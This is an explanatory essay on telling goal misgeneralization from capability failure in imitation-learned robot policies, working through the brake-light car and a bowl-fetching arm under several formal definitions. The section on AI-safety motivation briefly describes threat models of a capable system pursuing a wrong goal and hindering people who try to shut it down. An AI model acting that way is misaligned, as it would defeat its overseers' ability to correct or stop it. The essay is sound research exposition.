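# Wrong goal or lost capability: how to read the failures of imitation-learned policies

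## How robots learn by copying, and two ways the copying can go wrong

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it well, such as a person driving a car or steering a robot arm by remote control. A learning algorithm fits a function, which roboticists call a policy, to these recordings. The policy takes in what the robot observes at a given moment (camera images, the angles of its joints) and outputs what the robot does next (turn the wheel, close the gripper). The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) dates to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964.

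### From recordings to a policy

At each moment $t$, a recording holds an observation $X^t$ and the action $A^t$ that the expert took. Behavioural cloning pools these pairs and adjusts the policy $\pi$ until $\pi(X^t)$ is as close as possible to $A^t$, on average over the pool. This has the same form as ordinary supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs. There is no reward signal, so the policy is scored only on agreement with the expert, not on whether the car arrives or the dish ends up in the sink. The intended goal, meaning the task the demonstrator was getting done, therefore affects training only through the actions the demonstrator took to achieve it.

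Running a policy differs from labelling photographs because a robot's action changes what it observes next, whereas a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next photograph. Once the policy is in use, its own actions shape its observations, instead of the expert's actions as in training. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and an imitation-learned policy causes some of it itself, even when nothing else in the world has changed.

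The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describes how a robot trained by imitation usually fails. The gripper ends up in slightly the wrong spot, or knocks something over. The scene now looks a little unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another, bigger mistake more likely. The errors build on one another until the attempt fails, a process called compounding error. According to the company, getting such a robot to succeed some of the time is fairly easy, but getting it to succeed reliably is quite hard. The accompanying paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), adds that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

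Much current work on general-purpose robots uses vision-language-action (VLA) models. Engineers start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text, and train it further to produce movements. The result takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and puts out a short stretch of movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual training objective as

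$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim \mathcal{D}} \, \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the demonstrated movement that followed, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movement as probable as possible, given the observation and instruction that went with it. This is behavioural cloning with a language instruction added to the input.

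π0.5 is Physical Intelligence's model for household work, and a good example of how far the recipe can go. The problem it addresses is distribution shift from outside: as the company puts it in its announcement, *π0.5* (2025), every home has different objects in different places. Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Those recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training; the rest came from other robots and from sources such as captioned web images. When π0.5 runs, it first produces a short piece of text naming the next subtask ("pick up the plate") and then generates the movement for it, starting from random noise and refining that noise in ten steps. In three real homes that contributed nothing to the training data, it put dishes in sinks and laundry in baskets with consistent success, in runs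 of roughly two to five minutes.

Its successors no longer learn only from good demonstrations. π∗0.6 adds reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a reward. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) keep the likelihood objective but also train on failed attempts and on runs of policies that reinforcement learning had already improved, with labels for quality and mistakes. They write that VLA models before π0.7 often struggled to carry out fluently all the instructions in their own training data without fine-tuning for the particular task.

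### A brake light and a bowl

In the standard example of copying gone wrong, from de Haan and colleagues, two neural networks of identical design learn to drive a car from the same recordings. Model A receives an image that shows both the windshield and the dashboard, while model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on immediately when the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well. On the road, model B drives well and model A does not, because model A has learned to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

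A rule this bad can still fit the data well, as an example with invented numbers shows. One minute of driving recorded at ten frames a second gives 600 frames, and if the expert stops once and brakes for three seconds, the brake is on in 30 of them. If the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake if and only if the light is on" gives the wrong answer on the first frame of braking, before the light comes on, and on the first frame after braking ends, before the light goes off. It is right on the other 598 frames, or 99.7% of the time. Testing the rule on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the light tracks braking just as closely in those recordings.

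One of the two frames the policy gets wrong is the one in which the expert noticed the pedestrian. When the policy is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the brake light is off because nobody is braking, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. The light helped predict the expert's next action because it showed the expert's previous one, but when the policy drives, it shows only what the policy itself just did.

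Someone who could switch the dashboard light on by hand while the expert drives would quickly find the mistake, because the expert's braking would not change. Recordings alone contain no such test. De Haan and colleagues called this problem "causal confusion" in the first version of their paper and "causal misidentification" in the final text, though the title kept the older term. Its telltale symptom is that more information makes the policy worse, as with model A, which receives everything model B does plus the dashboard and drives worse.

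The story is a thought experiment, and de Haan and colleagues report no road trial of the two models. Their evidence on driving comes from results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, using a near-photorealistic setting built on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One policy received an overhead view and the car's past positions, while the other received only the view. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it went about half as far (144.92 against 268.95 on the study's distance measure) and collided about twice as often (6.49 times against 3.38), though the error ranges on the collision counts are wide and overlap. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, and de Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence. However, the comparison does not establish which feature of the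 history the policy relied on, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested a robot-arm policy, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The demonstrations had included putting a bowl on a cabinet. When asked to put a plate there instead, the policy can pick up the bowl with a clean grasp and set it on the cabinet, following much the same path as in the demonstrations.

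Both the car and the arm score zero by the usual measure, success at the task their designers wanted, and they seem to have failed for related reasons. Each policy relied on a cue that had accompanied the right action in the recordings but no longer called for it. The car relied on a lit indicator, and the arm on an instruction much like a familiar one. Yet the two failures look very different. Someone who watched the arm without hearing the instruction would think it had succeeded, but no one would think that of a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian.

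A policy has suffered a capability failure if it no longer does anything competently in its new conditions. If it stays competent but pursues a proxy, meaning a feature or task that matched the intended one in training but no longer does, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. The arm's failure looks like goal misgeneralization.

The car's failure is harder to classify as a wrong goal or a lost capability than it first appears. The car never had the skill of stopping for pedestrians, only a rule that matched the behavior of someone who did, so "lost" is not quite the right word. The car could also be described as performing perfectly, because it brakes exactly when the light is on. Most people would hesitate to call that a task, let alone a goal, but explaining why requires a definition of a task or goal, and existing definitions differ.

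### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction is older than the robots it now applies to. Mikulik (2019) set it out in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of joint work with Hubinger and others on a longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That work concerned the "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Mikulik wrote that in a new situation such a model may simply break, or it may competently achieve an objective other than the one its training rewarded.

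Mikulik proposed splitting robustness into two separate axes, capabilities and alignment. If they are separate, more robustness is not always good, and for some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik also admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either axis. Performance on the intended task is easy to score, but that score combines the two.

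Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, named and defined the two axes. A system has capability robustness if it performs well, even outside its training conditions, on its "behavioural objective", meaning whatever it appears to be optimising for. It has objective robustness if pursuing that objective perfectly would be acceptable by the standard of the objective used in training. One commenter objected that the meaning of "well" was unclear. Another, drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. Both objections also apply to robots, whose runs can be clumsy and misdirected at once.

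*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its present name, which Rohin Shah had suggested. An earlier draft had called it "objective robustness failure". The experimenters produced it in simple video games. An agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running to that end, past enemies and obstacles, when they put the coin somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then framed the idea so that it did not depend on reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to ask whether a policy trained purely by copying can show it.

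Shah and colleagues also give a clear, small example of why the difference matters. Their agent, trained with rewards in a simulated three-dimensional world, had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Its reward was much lower than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

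People who work on AI safety pay attention to this problem because of what could happen at larger scale. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system capably pursuing a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable system can only cause accidents. Mikulik gives the example of a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down.

The argument depends on how much the system can do, and with present robots a lost capability can easily do more harm than a wrong goal. A car that fails to brake may kill someone, while an arm that picks up the wrong piece of crockery wastes a few seconds of its owner's time. Even so, the arm's mistake is easier to miss than a stalled gripper, because a bowl standing neatly on a cabinet looks like finished work to anyone who doesn't remember that the instruction was for a plate.

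## Formal definitions of learning a wrong goal, applied to copied behaviour

Whether the brake-light car has a wrong goal or only a bad rule depends on what counts as having a goal. The formal definitions in use are all based on behaviour, and none requires the network to contain anything that represents a goal. They differ in what they compare the behaviour with, so a robot that learned by copying can have a wrong goal under one definition but not under another.

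### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their test of goal-directedness from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that one can predict what a system will do from its mechanism, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would do. The mechanism is the better choice for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. Treating the system as an agent works better for the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The network is entirely reactive, but its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a great deal. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the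 room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues made this into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a reward function, perhaps imperfectly. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy observed and did during one run. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

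In the left-hand sum, the "agent mixture", $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the prior probability of the reward function $R$, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory. The "device mixture" on the right does the same for fixed rules $d$. One can find the probability that a given rule produces $\tau$ by running the rule. Finding $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ requires a model of how a goal-seeker behaves. A popular model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so trajectories with more reward are more likely but mistakes remain possible.

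A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ holds on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule also gives each candidate goal a probability proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that an agent pursuing it would produce the trajectory. Langosco and colleagues infer a policy's behavioural objective this way. The definition can therefore identify the wrong goal as well as detect that there is one.

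### The gridworld in odds

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where the sums are small enough to compute. They wrote scripts to generate four kinds of trajectory. In the wrong-goal script, the policy takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. In the capability-failure script, the policy has memorised one path from one starting square and now starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorised path, it follows that path to the end.

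The agent mixture contains one goal for each accessible square, and all goals are equally probable at the start. Each agent takes a best step towards its goal with some probability and errs otherwise, and the calculation averages over all error rates. The table gives the published negative log-likelihoods (lower is a better fit) and the odds calculated from them.

| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Odds, agent to device |
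|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 |
| Robust policy, goal moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 |

If agents and devices start out equally probable, the odds are $e$ raised to the difference between the two figures. For the wrong-goal policy, that is $e^{30-14.1} = e^{15.9}$, or about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. For the capability failure, it is $e^{69-72} = e^{-3}$, or about 20 to 1 against. The published figures are rounded, however, and Langosco and colleagues give the capability failure a probability of 0.0674 of being an agent. That is about 14 to 1 against, which implies a gap of 2.6 rather than 3.

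The capability-failure row is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing at random among four directions for 50 choices gives a score of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$ on this scale, so the device mixture did about as well as random guessing and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Neither mixture captured a pattern in the choices, and the policy counts as a device only because the device mixture scored better than the agent mixture.

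The 8 million to 1 figure should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents in the calculation have access to their row and column, while the devices detect only what kind of square lies directly ahead. The comparison leaves out devices with access to the coordinates, which could store the right move for every square. Orseau and colleagues give an example in which the choice of hypotheses changes the conclusion. An object heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another. The device mixture scores 64.5 on this trajectory and a mixture of agents with one fixed goal each scores 92.1. Lower scores are better, so the object looks like a device. Agents that may occasionally switch goals score 30.3, which makes the object look like an agent. This matters for household robots because their chores consist of one subtask after another.

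Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A kitchen seen through a camera is a large environment in this sense.

### Capable of one task, consistent with another

Shah and colleagues' definition needs only a scoring function that rates a model on a dataset, without the mixtures or reward. Behavioural cloning has such a function. A model is "capable" of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training further on a little data. A model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if, without any tuning, it can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended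 task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one.

Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their own examples. The model must do well in training and badly in the new setting. It must have clear capabilities that it visibly keeps. And it must score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

One of their examples is close to imitation because the system learns from a person's past choices. An assistant books flights for Alice by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past bookings. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. For one booking, she chose between a non-stop night flight costing 7, a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. By her weights these score −10, −12 and −13, so she took the non-stop flight. The assistant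 happened to settle on weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give scores of 9, 1 and 3 and lead to the same choice. These weights also fit her other recorded booking. When a cheap non-stop day flight later appears beside an expensive non-stop night flight, the assistant books the expensive one.

Shah and colleagues say that what "quick tuning" should mean here is a thorny question, and for this example they allow a tuner to set the three weights directly. With that allowed, the assistant is capable of booking as Alice wishes, so this is goal misgeneralization. It is also capable of always booking the most expensive flight, but not of minimising daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

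The capability condition can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose instead that Alice cared about legroom, and that the flights she took happened to have the most. The assistant still chooses expensive night flights just as methodically, and she is just as unhappy. This is still goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the behaviour is goal-directed and the reward is low, but it is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because no setting of the three weights makes the assistant choose for legroom.

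The condition is also relevant to a reader's comment on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that accompanied the paper. The commenter thought the examples were capability failures, since an agent will of course fail if its surroundings change and it has no chance to adapt. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether such a failure is one of capability depends on how much adaptation the agent would need to do the intended task.

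### Success rates over a list of tasks

The third definition comes from a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), and it covers imitation explicitly. It starts from a set $C$ of tasks, which might be all the tasks a robot can receive instructions for. The policy takes the requested task as an input. Imitation training looks for the policy that minimises the difference from the expert's behaviour, averaged over the training tasks:

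$$\pi^*_{\rm IL} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\rm train}(C)}\big[\mathcal{L}_c\big].$$

Let $M_c$ measure how far a run achieved task $c$, for instance by success rate, and let $\pi_{c_1}$ be the policy when the request is $c_1$. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there are tasks $c_1$ and $c_2$, both with a positive probability of coming up in use, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_2}] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_1}].$$

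This means the robot was asked to do one task but is better at doing another. Anyone with a simulator and a success check for each task can measure this, which makes it much more practical than the mixtures.

The inequality is too weak by itself. A broken robot that achieves the requested task in 1% of runs and some other task in 2% satisfies it. The thesis also requires "capable" pursuit of the other goal, meaning that its metric is significantly higher than the metrics for most other goals in $C$. This helps, but it still only compares tasks with each other. A robot that does one wrong task in 10% of runs and never does any other would pass, and few people would call it competent. A minimum success rate would fix this, though someone would have to choose the number.

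### The car

Orseau and colleagues' formulas can be worked by hand for the brake-light car if only the brake pedal is scored. In a minute of driving at ten frames a second, with the light always off, the car takes 600 actions and never brakes. Their device model learns a separate action frequency for each situation. With two possible actions, it gives a run of $T$ identical actions in one situation a probability of $1/(T+1)$. An agent that takes its single best action at every step also gets $1/(T+1)$, multiplied by the prior weight of its goal. So the device account, "brake when the light is on", and the goal "keep the pedal in step with the light" both get 1/601 before the goal's prior weight is applied. If that goal is one of ten equally probable goals and no other goal fits as well, the device account is favoured by 10 to 1.

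That margin comes entirely from the prior and would be the same after an hour of driving, because both probabilities shrink at the same rate. The car is like Dennett's thermostat, with the device account slightly ahead. Orseau and colleagues reach a firmer verdict on an object that turns whenever it faces a wall. A simple reactive rule predicts its path far better than any of the goals on their list, even though the object may seem to want to avoid walls.

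Scoring the whole drive could change the result. If the car keeps to its lane and follows the bends, the goal "get down the road without stopping" predicts both the steering and the pedal, and the agent mixture might give the better prediction. The car also fails to stop for a pedestrian, so its reward is low, and the definition would then classify the failure as goal misgeneralization. De Haan and colleagues do not describe how the car steers, so the definition gives no firm answer.

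Shah and colleagues' definition allows simple proxies to count as goals. Their examples include an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow. If detecting snow is a goal, then matching an indicator light is hard to exclude. Whether the car's failure fits the definition then depends on whether the car is capable of braking for pedestrians. One test would be to mask the dashboard, train the network a little further, and see whether it learns to brake from much less data than a fresh network needs. It might, if it had already learned to pick out people and vehicles in order to steer. If it needed as much data as a fresh network, the failure would be one of capability. This test can't be run, because the car exists only in a thought experiment.

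The thesis definition gives the clearest answer, which is no. The car receives no instructions, so its set of tasks contains only driving. One could add "keep the pedal in step with the light", but the definition requires both tasks to have a positive probability in use, and nobody would ever request that one. This is a little awkward for the thesis's claim that goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion. The standard example of causal confusion does not meet the thesis's own definition of goal misgeneralization, so at the least the confusion can occur without it.

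The car does rely on a shortcut. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, distinguish shortcut reward functions, which they associate with goal misgeneralization, from shortcut policies. The car's rule fits the description of a shortcut policy better, because it links a cue directly to an action and requires no planning or skill.

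### The arm

The arm that puts the bowl on the cabinet when asked for the plate is an easy case for the thesis definition. A user might request either task, and under the plate instruction the arm succeeds at the bowl task more often than at the plate task. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, built benchmarks that suit this kind of scoring. Each of their simpler tasks pairs a cube with a plate, such as the yellow cube with the green plate, and the demonstrations cover every cube and plate but only some of the pairs. They observe that a policy asked for a new pair may instead carry out a demonstrated pair associated with a similar-looking scene. Because the pairs are listed in advance, a tester can check each run against all of them.

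Langosco and colleagues' definition very probably gives the same result, although nobody could compute the mixtures for a real arm. "Get the bowl onto the cabinet" is a short description that predicts a long sequence of joint movements. The main alternative is a device that replays a recorded path, and the two explanations predict different movements once someone moves the object. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues both swapped objects and shifted them. In all nine, the policy followed the wrong object to its new position, whereas a recording would have closed the gripper at the old one.

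*DeRail* (2026) compares the effects of altering the instruction and altering the camera images on the same five policies. When the instruction is altered, the arms often continue with recognisable manipulation, as if carrying out a plausible task, but when the images are altered, their movements become erratic. One arm, for example, repeatedly moves towards a basket while rotating. The erratic cases look like capability failures under any of the definitions, unless the list of goals includes being near the basket, in which case the rotating arm starts to look like an agent pursuing that goal.

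Shah and colleagues' definition is the difficult one to apply to the arm, because it requires the arm to be capable of the plate task. If the demonstrations never showed anyone lifting a plate, and plates slide out of this gripper, the arm might still put the bowl on the cabinet as neatly as ever, but the failure would be a lack of capability. If the arm handles plates well under other instructions, the failure is goal misgeneralization. A video of the failed run would look the same in both cases.

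What counts as quick tuning for a robot also matters. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests a very quick form. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a small push, which the system adds to the robot's movements during that interval without changing the network's weights. After the experimenters moved the base of a real arm, it succeeded at picking and placing a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. One correction for each failing series of trials, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised this to 30 of 30.

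The method works only when the arm already has the right target and misjudges how far or how hard to move, so it cannot redirect the arm to a different bowl. In simulation, Kwon and colleagues found that over 70% of the instructions on which two VLA models failed involved a wrong target or a missing plan, which the method cannot correct. If tuning means a correction of this kind, Shah and colleagues' definition strangely classes an arm that skilfully delivers the wrong dish as incapable of the intended task, making the error a capability failure. An arm that grasps the right plate a little too high still counts as capable, because the correction can fix its grasp.

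Further training gives a more sensible reading of capability. Yang and colleagues improved success on undemonstrated pairs, in simulation and on a real robot, without collecting demonstrations of them. They changed the instruction attached to a recorded scene and used existing recordings of the required skill to train the policy's response. This suggests that the policy had the skill but had not linked it to the instruction. It is not quite a test of capability in Shah and colleagues' sense, though, because Yang and colleagues built their method into the original fine-tuning instead of using it to repair a finished policy that had failed.

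The definition also needs to specify what "from scratch" means. If it means repeating all of a VLA model's training, including the pretraining on images and text, almost any fine-tuning counts as quick, and the arm counts as capable of nearly anything its gripper can physically do. If it means starting from the pretrained vision-language model, the condition rules out more tasks. The definition would be easier to apply to robots if it stated a fine-tuning budget, say twenty new demonstrations, and a success rate to reach.

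### No reward to score

Langosco and colleagues' definition includes the condition that "test reward is low", which is simple to check in reinforcement learning because the reward function still applies in the new environment. The coin in their video game is worth 10 points wherever the experimenters put it. Behavioural cloning scores only agreement with the demonstrator's recorded actions, and there are none for a new situation. Extending the score to that situation means deciding what the demonstrator would have done there, which depends on what the demonstrator was trying to do.

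Other formal treatments also take the true goal as given. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. A system misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective during training but, in new conditions, is optimal for a different objective and very poor by the original one. They prove that if a training method might return any policy that is optimal in training, it may return one that later pursues the wrong objective. The definition is an idealisation, since no real robot arm is optimal at anything, but the notion of ambiguity applies well to imitation learning. If every scene in a set of demonstrations appears with only one instruction, the recordings fit "do what the instruction asks" and "do what is usual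 in this scene" equally well.

The brake-light recordings are almost perfectly ambiguous, as the light is wrong on only two frames in 600. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover such cases. For rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that some policy acceptable in training will pursue the proxy in use if the share of training situations that could penalise the proxy is no larger than the shortfall from the best score allowed in training. Here that share is 0.3%. However, the theorem is about reinforcement learning, and their proposed remedy is to seek out situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal and train on them, which assumes a reliable reward for the true goal there. An imitator would need a demonstrator to go into those situations and act.

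Another option is to construct a reward. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, which applies the term "goal misgeneralization" to imitation learning, does this with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The method adapts CLIP using expert demonstrations and gives a policy rewards from the adapted network. These policies generalized better than policies that received only the text. But a reward adapted on demonstrations can pick up the same accidental cues as a policy trained on them, so it isn't independent evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

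In practice, people infer the purpose from whatever information is available, such as common knowledge of why drivers brake for the car, or the instruction that names the plate for the arm. But instructions can be ambiguous, and Kwon and colleagues' largest group of failures, about half of the failing instructions for each model, involves such ambiguity. When asked for "the middle bowl" among identical bowls, the policy takes the one in the middle of the camera image, but the intended bowl is the middle one in the row on the table. The arm competently takes a bowl, and whether it is the wrong one depends on which bowl the writer of the instruction had in mind.

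*More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes the same difficulty with a language model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This could reflect a wrong goal, but OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the answer. The post suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; if not, the ratings were at fault. InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another. Demonstrators can likewise disagree about which bowl is the middle one, which leaves no single intended goal to judge the arm against.

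## Whether a policy trained only to copy can have a goal

Deciding which bowl the demonstrator meant settles what the robot should have done, but not whether the robot has any goal of its own. Whether a policy trained only to match recorded actions can have a goal, rather than just habits, depends on what counts as a goal.

### Goals as predictions

Dennett argues that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps predict what it does, regardless of how it was trained or how it works inside. Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. On this view, a policy that learned by copying can have a goal in the same sense as one that learned from rewards.

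The predictions need to cover new situations. The forum post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules by searching through the possible replies, and the other looks up each position in a table of moves. Both play perfectly, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly but the table loses to almost anyone. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore lets us predict both programs' moves before the change, but only the searching program's moves after it.

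Demonstrations are a little like the table in that they pair situations with moves. A reader of the post remarked that goal-directed behaviour had gone into making the table. The post's author agreed and added that this goal need not be inside the system. Likewise, the person steering the robot wanted the dish in the sink, whatever the robot learned. But a network, unlike a table, has to fill in the gaps between recorded cases. When π0.5 puts dishes in the sinks of homes it never trained in, the description "get the dish into the sink" predicts its movements better than any list of recorded movements.

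The same post raises the possibility that people credit things with goals mainly when they don't understand them. People once explained rain by the wishes of a god, and stopped when they had a better explanation. "It is after the bowl" might be a similar placeholder for an explanation of a network with billions of weights. Someone who shares Dennett's view can accept this, because a placeholder still has to predict correctly, and a better account of the mechanism can replace it later.

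### Something inside that works as a goal

Others look for something in the system that functions as a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning system with three learned parts. One part estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how actions will change it, and a reward model scores the result. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines the ones that score well. Any goal it has is in the reward model. The mesa-optimiser that Hubinger and others described is the same general kind of system.

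This view explains why a wrong goal might cause more harm as a system becomes more skilled. If PlaNet's reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions make it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcome. Ngo and colleagues therefore warn that the usual ways of improving generalization may not help such a system, or may make it worse.

A cloned policy has no separate reward model. A single network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, though Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks do this. They cite evidence from Andreas (2022) that language models, which learn largely by predicting human text, represent the goals of the people they imitate and use those representations to imitate them better. One can extend the argument to robots. Demonstrators reach for each dish differently, depending on where it is and what is in the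 way. A network with limited capacity may predict this variation most efficiently by inferring what the demonstrator is trying to do.

The brake-light car shows the weakness in this argument. A preference for simple solutions favours relying on the indicator light, because that is a much simpler way to predict the expert's action than understanding pedestrians. The argument is much stronger when demonstrations vary a great deal and no single cue tracks the action than when one cue is nearly always enough.

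Looking for a goal inside the policy is also difficult, because two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about reading goals from weights, but it doesn't prove that the networks had no distinguishing features. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned.

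### Every policy maximizes something

If a goal is an objective that a system maximizes, then everything has one. An essay from the research group AI Impacts describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. One can give it a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. For a policy $\pi$ that takes action $\pi(h)$ after history $h$, the function is

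$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every policy maximizes its own version of this function, even one that breaks down completely. Rohin Shah used this point to argue that maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between maximizing a utility function and being goal-directed. An objective that someone can make fit afterwards is certainly different from one that helps to predict what the policy will do next.

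One way to keep that difference is to penalise complicated objectives, as Orseau and colleagues' priors do. The twitching creature's utility function is about as long as the record of its twitches, so it predicts nothing beyond that record. But this doesn't rule out silly objectives that are very short, such as "repeat the last action" or the even shorter "detect snow". A copycat policy, which chooses its next action mainly by repeating the previous one, maximises the first of these, and a car that holds its wheel steady as the road bends achieves it perfectly.

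The alternative is to count an objective as a goal only if it concerns the results of actions. This rules out "repeat the last action", which concerns only the actions themselves. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* draws roughly this line, allowing "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", though its author admits not knowing a theoretical way to tell the two kinds apart.

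### Classifiers that detect snow

Shah and colleagues count the wolf-and-husky classifier, a borderline case, as goal misgeneralization, with detecting snow as its wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues take a narrower view, arguing that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning.

A commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay by Nate Soares, defends the inclusive view well. The commenter argues that a "goal" is only whatever one can ascribe to a system to model its behaviour accurately, and that nobody is claiming the network has an innate aim. In training, "tell whether this is a husky" and "tell whether there is snow" fit the network's behaviour equally well. When the network is shown a husky on grass, only the description about snow still fits. In the same way, the agent's proxy became apparent when it ran past its coin to the end of the level.

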